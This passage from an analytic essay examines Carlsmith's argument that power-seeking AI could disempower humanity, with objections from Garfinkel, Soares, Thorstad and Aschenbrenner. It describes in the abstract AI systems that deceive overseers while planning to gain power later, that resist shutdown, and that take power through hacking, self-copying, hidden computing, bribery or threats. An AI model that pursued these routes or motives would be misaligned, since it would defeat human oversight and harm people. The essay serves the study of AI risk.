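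Carlsmith agreed that he would be more optimistic if power-seeking emerged only from the system as a whole. He observed that Google is an agent in some sense, but that anyone who treats it as a very large human will often mispredict its behaviour. He still warned against assuming that modular systems are safe. A neural network might develop separate modules during training, but these would help only if they made the network easier to understand or control.

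Suppose, for example, that the automated chief executive's third module is slightly too lenient about bribery. If bribery is profitable, the other modules will tend to select plans that exploit the mistake, even though engineers could inspect every module and find no desire for power.

### Does planning deserve its own condition?

Garfinkel also doubts that planning matters for the reason Carlsmith gives. He sees planning as a way to improve behaviour through simulated experience, and in principle real experience can produce the same behaviour. A chess program that never looks ahead will eventually learn to protect its queen if it plays enough games, because the queen is useful in so many positions. Instrumental convergence should therefore apply both to systems that plan and to systems that only learn from experience.

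He did think planning was dangerous in a different way, because it can hide what a system is learning. He imagined a Bond villain who has to learn world conquest by practicing, the way people learn to ride a bicycle. His early attempts would be clumsy and public, so someone would stop him. A villain who could rehearse in his head would give no such warning. An AI system that tries out strategies in an internal simulation is more like the second villain if its developers can't read the simulation.

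Carlsmith replied that they were using the word "planning" differently. He meant the planning a system does when deciding how to act, whatever kind of training produced it. He thought some tasks couldn't be done any other way, such as arriving on a new planet and having to build a working car from unfamiliar materials by a deadline. Seizing power from people who are trying to prevent it is similar, because nobody gets thousands of practice attempts. That is a good reason to keep planning as a condition, and it fits with Garfinkel's point about the villain.

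Soares, in his *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, suspects that he considers planning a much weaker condition than Carlsmith does. He thinks any system that can design something to do a specific job in the real world is already planning, because it has to concentrate on the facts that affect the job. A model trained to predict the position of every atom in an enzyme will spend most of its effort on atoms in the middle, though the designer may only care whether the binding site reacts. Something has to direct attention to the binding site, and Soares calls that planning. It makes no difference to him whether the system acts directly or only produces designs for people to build.

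Carlsmith's definition already allows for systems that only produce designs, and he had some sympathy with the rest. But he asked whether the planning needed for a design task would extend to seeking power. Squirrels, for example, bury nuts for the winter without necessarily taking other steps that would help them survive it. He called this kind of behaviour "sphexish", after the *Sphex* wasp, which is known for repeating a fixed routine. Soares agreed that a sphexish way of building world-saving technology would be the best option anyone knows of, but did not expect one to work.

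Soares also put less weight on strategic awareness than Carlsmith did, partly because he was thinking of systems that people might use to end the danger. He gave about even odds that those systems would be strategically aware. Carlsmith replied that the systems worth worrying about are different, because the argument for instrumental convergence depends on strategic awareness.

This exchange shows how easily the meaning of "planning" can change partway through the argument. In the weak sense, a system plans if it concentrates on what matters for a task, while in the strong sense, it will use any effective means it knows of, including power. Evidence that useful systems must plan in the weak sense does not show that they will seek power. Carlsmith himself warns that this is among the most likely ways for his abstractions to mislead.

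### Why a planner might leave power alone

Many people understand how power would be useful to them but make little effort to get it. Carlsmith argues that this depends on their circumstances. Few people try to start a billion-dollar company, because the effort seldom pays off, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Laws, ethics and other people of similar ability also restrain them. An AI system might face fewer of these limits.

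He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks. When the seekers learned to get in with a ramp, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside. The designers had not rewarded the agents for controlling objects, but they had not discouraged it either, and it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

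Garfinkel's counterexample is a couch potato who makes plans and knows what power is, but mostly stays at home playing video games. Garfinkel thinks that talk of "objectives" makes such behaviour seem harder to produce than it is. It makes the couch potato sound like an object with thousands of powerful rockets strapped to it, which will fly off if a single rocket is misplaced. Real couch potatoes don't seem to depend on such a delicate balance.

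Carlsmith answered that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He said it is harder to build a couch potato that also significantly outperforms humans at things like science, hacking and persuasion. But he conceded that many excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other ways, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more interested in power.

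Another of Garfinkel's examples is a stronger objection to the thesis as Carlsmith stated it. Developers train an AI system not to hurt its overseers and not to walk through fire exits. They penalise anything resembling violence, but the training environment has only one fire exit. In a new environment, the system still avoids violence but sometimes walks through other fire exits. It is misaligned but shows no sign of seeking power. Carlsmith accepted that the example was useful and that his account needed more clarity here. Power helps a system bring about an outcome, but it is much less clear how it would help a system whose only fault is that it walks through fire exits it was trained to avoid.

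### The strong thesis

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the thesis move too quickly between three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

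He illustrates the differences with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He hopes his employer will keep paying him every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people seek power over the whole world, and most would not enjoy having it.

An AI system that schedules operations for a hospital might fit in more patients if it had more computing power. The weak thesis, Goal Realization, implies nothing beyond that. If the strong thesis is true, we should expect systems like this to take computers from other people and to keep taking power until nobody could stop them.

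Thorstad thinks that Carlsmith's argument needs the strong thesis and that the usual defences don't establish it. One defence is that systems may be misaligned, either because developers reward the wrong thing or because a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Thorstad accepts that both happen, but points out that misalignment can be minor, as in a system that slightly overvalues green tea. To be catastrophic, a system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that it outweighed everything. Known failures are much milder. In one, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests.

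He expects language models to make fewer such mistakes because they understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no, saying that its goal was to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

This answer is better evidence of what GPT-4o understands than of what it would do. Carlsmith distinguished the two in 2021. He expected advanced systems to understand what people want, and thought the main difficulty would be getting them to pursue it for its own sake. A successful swindler, for example, has to understand honesty well to deceive people. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes a similar distinction, but says that anyone who expects AI systems to lack moral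 motivation has to argue for that expectation.

### Counting possible goals

The other defence is mathematical. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in a certain sense, most goals favour keeping options open. They defined the power an agent has in a situation *s* as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent would get from *s* onwards if it acted optimally, and R(s) is the reward for *s* itself. E means the average over the goals the agent might have, weighted by their probability. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly how well the agent could expect to do from *s* before its goal is known.

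The proof works by swapping rewards between outcomes. As a simplified example, suppose an agent can either shut down or stay on and then enter a red room or a blue room. The rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so staying on is best in two-thirds of the cases. With nine rooms, it would be best in nine-tenths.

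Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is far less extreme than disempowering humanity. In the theorem, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which would also be useful to an agent that wanted to save the whales.

He also shows that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states and there are nine rooms, the best outcome will be in Dreamland for twenty of every twenty-nine ways of placing the top reward. Perhaps most agents would then go to Dreamland, and the danger would have an easy fix. Or perhaps a sensible agent would regard all twenty states as much the same, and we can't predict much about its behavior by counting states.

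Thorstad denies that a goal is likely just because many possible goals resemble it. In his example, he assigns a value of 1 to helping an old lady across the street and −100 to robbing her. Swapping these values would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options also doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal.

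Garfinkel makes a similar point with a toy car that can keep its engine off, or turn it on and then choose among many speeds. Almost all its possible paths require the engine to be on. But if people penalise the car whenever it starts the engine, it should quickly learn to leave it off, and adding thousands of intermediate speeds would not make this harder to learn.

In his 2024 paper, Thorstad adds that we can infer little from such theorems about the choices of human designers. The theorems also treat AI systems as wise enough to defeat humanity but simple enough to model with basic reinforcement learning. These are strong reasons not to use the theorems as forecasts. They weaken Carlsmith's argument less, because it relies mainly on the ways training can go wrong, not on the number of possible goals.

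### How strong a thesis the argument needs

Thorstad's strong thesis is about "a wide range of intelligent agents", but Carlsmith's premise 4 requires only that some deployed systems seek power and do great harm, so a few bad systems might be enough. If such systems are rare, though, developers should find it easier to avoid building them, which makes premise 3 less likely and offsets some of this advantage.

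Carlsmith also doesn't require any single system to seek power over everyone. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, he imagines many powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. They compete and keep one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. None of these systems needs the goal of ruling the world, so Thorstad's observation that few people want that is less relevant, though it would still count against scenarios in which one AI system takes over.

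Thorstad states Carlsmith's premises without their conditions, which makes it harder to see where his objection applies. The disempowerment premise already takes it as given that AI systems would seek power at great cost to people, and leaves open only whether they would go far enough to disempower everyone. The objection should therefore reduce confidence mainly in two earlier premises, 3 and 4.

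The objection to those premises is serious because showing that power would be useful doesn't show how much harm a system would accept to get it. Carlsmith has since conceded that his report paid too little attention to the details of an AI system's motivation and to the trade-offs the system would face before it became overwhelmingly powerful. A would-be bank robber has to consider how likely he is to be caught, what he would lose and how much he minds robbing people. A misaligned AI system might decide against a power grab for similar reasons.

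Developers could also train systems to dislike seizing power, even if their other objectives remained imperfect. Garfinkel thinks this may be fairly easy, and Carlsmith calls it one of his main sources of optimism. But Carlsmith says a system that has learned not to kill people might freeze them instead. He adds that developers can't penalise everything that looks like power-seeking, because they want AI systems to seek some kinds of power, such as useful information.

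Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that human feedback could turn a harmless assistant into a competent world conqueror, because people would have to keep rewarding worse and worse behaviour. Carlsmith is more worried that people will reward good behaviour from a system that is behaving well only to gain power later. Planning and strategic awareness matter most here, since a system without them could not follow such a strategy.

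### Planning and awareness in current agents

In 2023, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* found strong conceptual arguments for power-seeking but no public examples of AI systems seeking power because of misaligned goals. The review drew partly on interviews with six researchers on existential risk from AI, one of whom suggested that the systems of the time were not goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking.

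AI agents in 2026 plan in Carlsmith's sense. Kirgis and colleagues tested research agents, and the best way to predict what those agents would do next was to assume they were trying to answer a research question. Carlsmith's uncertainty about GPT-3 no longer applies to language models that work as agents like these.

It is harder to judge whether current models have strategic awareness. They can explain what more computing power or a shutdown would mean for an AI system, so they have much of the relevant knowledge, but the definition also requires them to use it in their plans. The research agents left much of their budget unspent, even though larger tests might have shown that some of the ideas they dropped were worth pursuing. This fits Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, but poor research judgement could explain it equally well.

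The AI systems that hacked outside organisations during tests in 2026 are more worrying, but a successful break-in doesn't show why a system did it. A system might break in only to finish its assigned task, or to gain lasting control. The evidence that it was seeking lasting control would be stronger if it kept its access after the task was over, or tried to stop people from taking that access away.

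## How separate power grabs could add up to human disempowerment

A system that seeks lasting control may still fail to get it. Carlsmith treats the move from seeking power to gaining and keeping it as a large step, and his own comparisons illustrate its size. The high-impact failure premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He also cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone about $16 trillion, yet the country's government, courts and army stayed in human hands. Supporting the disempowerment premise requires explaining how damage that people can survive leads to a world they can no longer control.

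Carlsmith's argument here depends on the words "in aggregate" in that premise. Many systems could each gain some power, and together those gains could disempower humanity, even if no single system could take over the world or was trying to.

### A loss without a winner

Writers on AI risk often imagine one misaligned system dominating the world, which Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario. In a multipolar scenario, many systems or actors have comparable power and none dominates. Carlsmith's premise covers both, because it depends only on how much power humans have left. Suppose one system has gained control of a shipping network, another trades shares from servers that nobody can find, and a third gives advice that a government no longer dares to ignore. These systems might have nothing in common or even work against one another, but enough of them would leave people with few important decisions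 to make.

Such gains add up only if people fail to reverse them. In a reply to Open Philanthropy's reviewers, Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that people would undo every power grab short of a world takeover. He imagines a system that hacks its way out, copies itself onto the internet and secretly starts making money. It might become one more problem the world is dealing with. Humanity's position would then depend on whether AI systems gained power faster than people took it back.

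One power grab could also set off others. A misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years after deployment, because openly seeking power would risk detection. If other systems then disrupted society badly enough, the risk might become worth taking. Looting in a blackout can spread in a similar way without anyone organising it, because each break-in keeps the police busy and makes the next one safer.

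People might also give AI systems much of their power. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans, which work in a laboratory in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, and they can make their users rich or win elections for them. Anyone who refuses to use them loses to competitors who use them. As people use the chimpanzees for more tasks, the chimpanzees get chances to take power for themselves. They might never have to deceive anyone, since some people would use them despite knowing the danger.

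His main analogy for the disempowerment premise is the position of chimpanzees. They have almost no say in their own future, even though no person or institution rules the world and humans compete and go to war with one another.

Carlsmith calls a broader version of the analogy, in which humans control the fate of chimpanzees because they are more intelligent, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate, and human control over other species has limits. Most importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control much of how they build AI systems and what power they give them. Humans would also start out controlling all the world's governments, armies and power stations, while chimpanzees never had anything comparable. The analogy is good evidence that a species can lose out without a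 single ruler emerging, but poor evidence that this will happen to humans.

### When the human position becomes tenuous

Carlsmith names two conditions that would together make the human position "tenuous", however quickly AI had developed:

- basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways;
- those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

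Misalignment and AI control of the economy would each be less worrying alone. Misaligned systems that ran only a small part of the economy would have little bargaining power, and an economy run by aligned systems could still serve people.

Control of growth can pass to AI systems long before control of existing wealth does. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose misaligned systems hold 1% of the world's resources. Their holdings grow by 30% a year and everyone else's by 3%. After *t* years, the ratio of AI holdings to human holdings is

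(1/99) × (1.30/1.03)^t

After ten years, the AI systems account for just over half of each year's growth, although they still hold less than a tenth of all resources. They hold about half after twenty years and 99% after forty. If aligned systems let people grow their own holdings by 25% a year, the misaligned systems would need more than a century to reach half.

A government can pass laws or send soldiers to a data centre, so having resources is not the same as having power. But the example shows why "tenuous" is the right word, because both of Carlsmith's conditions could hold while people still owned nine-tenths of everything and had time to act. In the example, much also depends on whether people have aligned systems that can keep up.

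### Five kinds of take-off

"Take-off" is the transition from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often run together:

- **Fast take-off:** the transition takes very little time.
- **Discontinuous take-off:** it happens much faster than past trends would have suggested.
- **Concentrated take-off:** it leaves one actor or group, possibly an AI system itself, with much more powerful AI than anyone else.
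- **Intelligence explosion:** AI helps to improve AI, and this feedback makes capabilities grow explosively for a time.
- **Recursive self-improvement:** a particular system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to improve itself again.

A take-off can fit one description without fitting the others. If capabilities have been doubling every few months for years, another year of the same would be fast but not discontinuous. It need not be concentrated, since ten companies could go through it at the same time. It could also happen without feedback, for example if someone found software that could exploit a large amount of computing power that was already available. And a system that improves itself may gain less each time until it stops improving, so feedback need not lead to an explosion.

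Carlsmith assumes none of the five, though he thinks some readers believe the danger requires them. They matter most to whether one system or actor ends up dominant, which his premise doesn't require, but they still affect how likely disempowerment is. A fast take-off leaves people less time to learn from failures and can turn a lead of a few months into an enormous lead in ability. A slower one gives people time to build defences, so Carlsmith is less confident that it would end in disempowerment. His argument covers more possible futures because it doesn't assume a sudden take-off, but in many of those futures the AI systems would face stronger opposition.

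### Ways of gaining power, and their limits

An AI system's success in seeking power depends on the strength of the opposition as well as on its own ability. By the time APS systems exist, people will probably have much better ways to detect and resist misbehaving AI, including other AI systems. Misaligned systems may also have to contend with one another. Carlsmith warns against treating "better than human" as if it meant "able to do anything physically possible". He lists the main ways a system might gain power, partly to show how each could fall short.

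A system could start by improving itself. This might take computing power, data, and trial and error, and some trials might run no faster than real-world events. If the system was very expensive to train, improving it could cost even more. Self-improvement matters because a system that outperforms the best individuals may still lose to the best organisations, especially those with aligned AI.

More computing power would let a system run more copies of itself, run them faster or train new systems. But in an economy full of AI, many others will want the same chips, and a factory to make them costs billions of dollars. Money would help, and a system could get it by stealing, investing, selling services or gaining influence over rich people. How much it could get would depend on its abilities, what it started with and who was competing with it.

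Hacking could give a system money, information, computers and control of machinery. Its success would depend on how its skill compares with the defences of its time, which may be much better than today's. Secrecy would make other ways of gaining power easier, and a system might hide behind a shell company or impersonate a human. But factories and laboratories are hard to hide, and banks, governments and computing companies monitor what happens on their premises. Carlsmith adds that misaligned systems might eventually operate in the open, with some people's support.

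An AI system could control automated factories, vehicles and weapons more easily than equipment that needs human workers. The more of the world people have automated, the more this would help the system. For work that isn't automated, it would need people, whom it could pay, persuade, deceive or threaten, but any of them might quit or go to the police.

An AI system might also seek broader social influence by lobbying for weaker monitoring, supporting a politician or spreading mistrust to make institutions less able to respond. It would face experienced competitors, since companies, parties and foreign governments already do these things. It could also gain power by developing new technology, but that may require workers, laboratories and slow physical experiments.

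Coordination could give AI systems a large advantage, because copies of one system might share information and act together better than any human group. Systems with quite different objectives might also cooperate against people, but they would need a reason to partner with each other rather than with people.

The last item on the list is destructive capacity, which a system could use to harm or threaten people. AI systems might be hard to deter because they could keep backup copies and have no known location to strike. Humans would also have advantages, since people built the world's infrastructure for human use. A misaligned system might be unwilling to use violence, because its training could have removed that tendency but left others. It could instead gain most of its power peacefully, by selling things that people want.

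None of these methods looks sufficient alone, but they support one another. Money buys computing power, for example, which lets a system do more paid work. The limits on them are also connected, because a system that people detect may lose its money and its computers at once. Many of these limits exist because the world depends on human workers and human-run institutions. They would weaken as AI systems took over more of the economy, so the disempowerment premise is much more plausible late in that process than early on.

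### Aschenbrenner's case for competition

Leopold Aschenbrenner accepted that misaligned systems could do damage on the scale of climate change. In his answers to Open Philanthropy's questions, he argued that people would very probably stop them from taking over the world, because many other advanced AI systems would already exist.

He sees human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. China, he wrote, is very misaligned, has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, controls the second-largest military in the world and probably seeks power. He was worried about China, but he thought that competition generally restrains such agents very well. Amazon also has great power and aims that differ from humanity's, yet society keeps it in check. In his view, people who expect AI to escape these restraints through sheer intelligence tend to assume "foom", a sudden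 jump that leaves one system far ahead of everyone else.

Carlsmith replied that his main worry doesn't require a jump or a single dominant system. Unless people solve alignment in a way that keeps working as AI improves, misaligned systems in general may become much more capable than humans working together with the tools they control. Competition among AI systems helps humans only if humans can compete too, so these systems could keep the power they gained while still competing with one another, like the rival click-maximisers described earlier.

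This is a good reply to the examples of China and Amazon. Competition between shops benefits shoppers because shoppers have the money. Amazon also needs human staff and must obey human courts, and the countries that restrain China are human institutions too. Aschenbrenner's examples show that competition works among agents that depend on people. They are much weaker evidence about AI systems that could trade mainly with one another.

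The disagreement is then about whether humans would stay competitive. Carlsmith sees two ways they might:

- They build aligned APS systems that can match the misaligned ones.
- They can't build such systems but have enough other advantages, such as narrower AI tools, good cybersecurity, control of computing power and existing armies.

He would be very glad to have aligned systems, but fears they might be too hard to build, or too slow or costly to compete once made safe. He calls relying on the other advantages "a temporary fix if it works at all", at least if frontier systems keep improving. Aschenbrenner expects much more from those advantages, and most of the exchange is about them.

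He thought capable language models and narrow AI systems would give people ample "firepower". For example, a misaligned system would probably have to hack infrastructure to control it, and would face specialised cyber-defence systems. Carlsmith agreed that good defences would help a great deal, but he suspected attackers would have the advantage, and pointed out that a system could also gain power by persuading, threatening or trading with people. Carlsmith also expected APS systems to be better than narrow tools at science, strategy and other work that brings power, because they can plan and understand their situation. He said it would be "a big source of comfort" if this turned out to be false.

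Aschenbrenner also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another. For example, American and Chinese military systems would have instructions to oppose each other, and both countries would have strong reasons to make sure they did. Carlsmith doubted that people could rely on a misaligned system to fight another. They would have to control its opportunities and incentives closely, which is a large part of the alignment problem. They would also be tempted to give it more resources and freedom to help it win.

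Aschenbrenner's most concrete proposal was to control computing power. AI systems run on physical machines, so the US Navy could stop chip shipments to a misaligned system and missiles could destroy its data centres. He saw no reason why people would let such a system gain a large share of the world's computing power.

Carlsmith agreed that the need for computing power would help people track the largest systems. But running a system takes much less computing power than training it, so a trained system might be dangerous with only a small share of the world's total. It could make its software more efficient, hide its machines, rent other people's or persuade people to protect it. It might also work for a company or a government, in which case an attack on its data centre could start a war. Those in charge might not be sure anything was wrong, or might face too many projects to stop them all.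 These are serious obstacles to stopping a system, but most take time to arise. The need for computing power looks like a much stronger check on one conspicuous system than on hundreds that are already part of ordinary business.

Aschenbrenner doubted most that the systems' failures would be correlated. He thought humans would lose to many systems only if all of them failed in the same way and cooperated from the start to deceive people. Somebody would surely notice, he argued, or one of the systems would expose the others. He found it especially implausible that rival countries would put similar systems in charge of all their armies.

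In reply, Carlsmith distinguished between many systems being misaligned, many systems being deceptive, and those systems working together. Only widespread misalignment is essential to his argument, and he thought it could have a simple common cause. If nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This could happen even if the builders shared no code or plans, just as rival manufacturers could all make aircraft with the same weakness before anyone understood metal fatigue. Misalignment could also be widespread if the only known methods of alignment made systems too weak or expensive to compete.

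Unsolved alignment explains why many systems might have faulty objectives, but not why they would all act on them or why the results would add up instead of cancelling out. Carlsmith expected complicated bargaining between humans and misaligned systems, not a united "AI bloc", and took some comfort from this. He also favored encouraging AI systems to expose one another, though he expected this to help only for a while. In the report, he considered arrangements in which humans share power with misaligned systems they can't remove, but he doubted these would last because the systems would still have reasons and opportunities to gain more.

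The reviewer and the author both mostly discuss worlds in which either alignment fails almost everywhere or humans stay in control. *The polarity problem*, a draft posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a case in between. If each superintelligent system had only a one in ten chance of being aligned, humanity would probably lose if there were just one. If there were many, a tenth of them might be on humanity's side, which might be enough to prevent that loss. Much of this benefit would disappear if misalignment had a common cause, because the systems would then tend to be all aligned or all misaligned.

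### Soares and decisive strategic advantage

In Nate Soares's view, the danger hardly depends on separate power grabs adding up. Much of his reasoning in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage.

He also thinks that destruction is easier than rescue. To end the danger, people would have to use AI to stop any other system from destroying the world, while leaving the future in good hands. He calls this a pivotal action. A system indifferent to humanity could choose from many cruder actions. To argue that such a system could find one, he points to the microscopic machines discussed earlier and to the history of physics. Electricity and nuclear fission gave people powers that earlier generations could hardly have imagined, and he expects a better mind to find more. If people lost control of such a system, it might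 also improve itself and become more dangerous surprisingly quickly.

Soares therefore thinks that few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this view. If Soares is right, the high-impact failure premise and the disempowerment premise are much harder to separate, because the same event would usually satisfy both.

Carlsmith asked how Soares's outlook would change if take-off were slower or a decisive advantage were harder to get. According to a summary of his answer, Soares considered it "pretty open-and-shut" that such advantages were available to a system that could think well enough. Carlsmith had said that takeover stories get harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and unlimited hacking. Soares replied that those abilities, along with directly hacking human minds and exploiting undiscovered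 physics, were easily sufficient. His answer explains why he is worried but doesn't show what would happen if AI systems lacked those abilities.

Carlsmith's aggregate argument is stronger on this point because power can accumulate through ordinary business, politics and theft. But slow accumulation also gives people many more chances to resist than a sudden attack would, which weakens the argument.

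In his replies to Aschenbrenner, however, he calls it plausible that a single actor with a realistic lead could turn that lead into a decisive advantage, even without an extremely sudden take-off. He accepts that anyone who believes this must explain why no country or company has yet taken over the world. As possible explanations, he suggests that advanced AI would bring more powerful technology and faster change, and that power has tended to become more centralised over history.

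### Whether APS systems would be enough

An APS system can be a specialist that outperforms every human hacker but does nothing else well. A million copies of it might steal a great deal, but they couldn't discover drugs or run chip factories, so they couldn't drive most of the world's growth. AI systems would have to do most kinds of important work to drive that growth, which is far more than premise 1 requires.

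Carlsmith's replies to Aschenbrenner also assume stronger systems than the APS definition implies. His click-maximisers are "very powerful", and he describes misaligned systems in general as "much smarter and more capable" than cooperating humans and their tools. He expects the other human advantages to fail mainly because frontier systems keep improving. The conclusion of the shorter version of his report also goes beyond the definition, comparing AI to a second advanced species "potentially much more powerful than we are".

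He has a reasonable defence. The disempowerment premise doesn't require the weakest APS systems to do the disempowering, so a forecaster may include any stronger ones that follow by 2070. But this adds an unstated assumption that capabilities keep rising after a trillion dollars of damage and that people keep deploying the new systems. An APS system that was very good at AI research might help capabilities keep rising, subject to the limits on self-improvement described above.

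Large numbers of AI systems might make up for some of the ability each one lacks. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith says it isn't clear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over many fast, easily copied systems only somewhat better than humans. He uses this to suggest that weaker systems might restrain the first superintelligence. But systems strong enough to do that may also be strong enough to disempower the humans relying on them for protection.

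He calls this kind of situation a "global vulnerability condition". Humanity is in one when it keeps its power only because people successfully restrict what AI systems can do, or because the systems choose not to take power when they have a real chance. He thinks people may well avoid a single superintelligence with a decisive advantage, but expects it to be much harder to avoid depending on the good behaviour of many powerful systems at once.

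His later writing therefore better explains how large numbers of AI systems could disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that systems at the APS threshold would be enough, because it mainly discusses a world on its way to superintelligence. Power-seeking could lead to disempowerment without superintelligence, but only if AI systems can collectively do most of the work on which human power depends. The first APS systems might be far from that, so anyone judging the premise should include the chance that AI won't reach that level by 2070.

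### Why many systems would act

*On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), also by Carlsmith, makes the phrase "in aggregate" more precise. A group of AI systems might be able to coordinate a takeover, or humans might lose their power if enough systems sought it during the same period without coordinating. Carlsmith distinguishes cases where this period is short from those where it is long.

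In his 2025 essay, he says that any story about many systems must explain why all the relevant ones are misaligned. If the systems coordinate, the story must also explain how, why they agree on this plan, and why they don't make a deal with humans instead. Partners with different goals have to divide the gains, so each gets less than a single winner would. If the systems act separately, the story must explain why they all do so within the necessary period. A longer period makes the coincidence less surprising, but gives people more time to deal with one system before the next one acts.

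A war or natural disaster could give many systems a chance to seize power at the same time. An initial revolt could do the same if other systems joined, either hoping to share the gains or expecting people to clamp down on all AI systems afterwards. These triggers are possible, but they make the scenario more specific than "in aggregate" suggests.

An AI's motives for seeking power are harder to explain when success is uncertain. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments rely heavily on systems that could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such a system could ignore the consequences of failure and choose a method that avoided anything it disliked doing. He uses Bostrom's example of a system that takes over the world just to make sure it has produced one paper clip. Takeover would look much less attractive to that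 system if the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the paper clip destroyed.

Carlsmith has conceded that his 2021 report gave little attention to such trade-offs. This is a larger problem for the aggregate argument than for Soares's, because failure is a greater risk for a system that can do less alone, and such a system may be more inclined to keep working with people.

In the comments under the 2024 essay, one reader extended this thought, arguing that an AI system that wanted paper clips could lawfully sell its services and buy an enormous number of them, which might be better than fighting a war it could lose. He expected future wars to set some humans and AI systems against others, not all AI systems against all humans. Another commenter replied that a takeover need not involve fighting. AI systems might bribe politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories,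 which would then boil the oceans. The first reader said he would count that as violent and unlawful, but conceded that his argument didn't address a peaceful, lawful takeover in which people voluntarily handed control to AI over time.

That concession leaves open the route that requires the least from each system. None would have to risk a revolt, because each could gain a little more property, business or authority by legal means. The result would meet Carlsmith's premise only if the systems were gaining power in ways their designers had not intended. If the designers wanted them to accumulate wealth and they did it well, people could lose control of the economy without any misaligned power-seeking, and his estimate would not cover that outcome.

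## Whether people would correct the failures in time

If AI systems gain power gradually, people have time to take it back. Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean that people notice a system is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. Humanity would lose its power permanently only if correction failed on an enormous scale and kept failing.

Some failures are easy to correct. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a laboratory notices that an AI system has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the system down. The failure would be much harder to correct if the system had hacked into computers around the world and copied itself onto an unknown number of them. Carlsmith thinks people might well correct enough failures to avert catastrophe, but that this is not guaranteed.

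### Learning from early failures

Carlsmith expects the first failures to come from relatively weak systems, which are easier to stop and worse at predicting when someone will catch them. If such a system seeks power in a misaligned way and people notice and correct it, he calls the episode a "warning shot". The system might lie to people, break out of a contained environment, access resources without permission or tamper with its own rewards. Developers might also provoke such behaviour deliberately in settings where they are confident they can control it. Only strategically aware systems count, so he excluded GPT-3's false statements.

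A warning shot is evidence about the methods that produced the system. If a developer's training produced one model that tries to break out, the developer's other models may have the same fault. Carlsmith would therefore prefer these failures to come early, while they are easy to contain and researchers still have time to work on the cause.

After a serious incident, people usually do more than switch off the system responsible. Companies recall products, legislatures pass laws, governments sign agreements and engineers change their safety standards. Carlsmith calls these responses corrective feedback loops, because each failure changes the conditions under which people build and use later systems. He can imagine people containing a series of worsening failures in which AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure and manipulate large numbers of people. A frightening enough failure might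 lead to worldwide bans on certain automated systems, even if such bans had seemed out of the question before.

Carlsmith points to technologies that people have limited more than a simple look at the incentives would suggest. Accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, although he thinks this plausibly did more harm than good. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950. Scientists could probably clone humans, but societies reject the idea, mainly on ethical grounds.

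None of these precedents is very close to AI. Few people want to buy clones, and no company loses customers because a rival makes them. Nuclear weapons bring power, but making them takes rare materials and large plants that inspectors can find, while anyone who steals a trained AI model can copy it. Nuclear power is the best commercial comparison, but countries that gave it up could burn coal or gas instead. Giving up AI systems that outperform every human scientist would be a greater sacrifice if nothing else could do their work.

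Carlsmith gives another reason for hope in his reply to Nate Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He thinks developers will probably release systems in limited settings, see what goes wrong and reduce a system's influence when it misbehaves, rather than press one "big red deploy button" and hope for the best. For example, he doesn't expect an army to put its first advanced AI system in charge of its nuclear weapons. He expects most of the delay in deployment to come from bureaucracy, regulation and fear of new technology, and less of it from special concern about alignment.

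### Why warnings might not be enough

Noticing a problem doesn't solve it, and some apparent solutions only hide it. If developers penalise a system whenever they catch it lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect, rather than to stop lying. Carlsmith adds that the training itself might teach the system which lies get caught.

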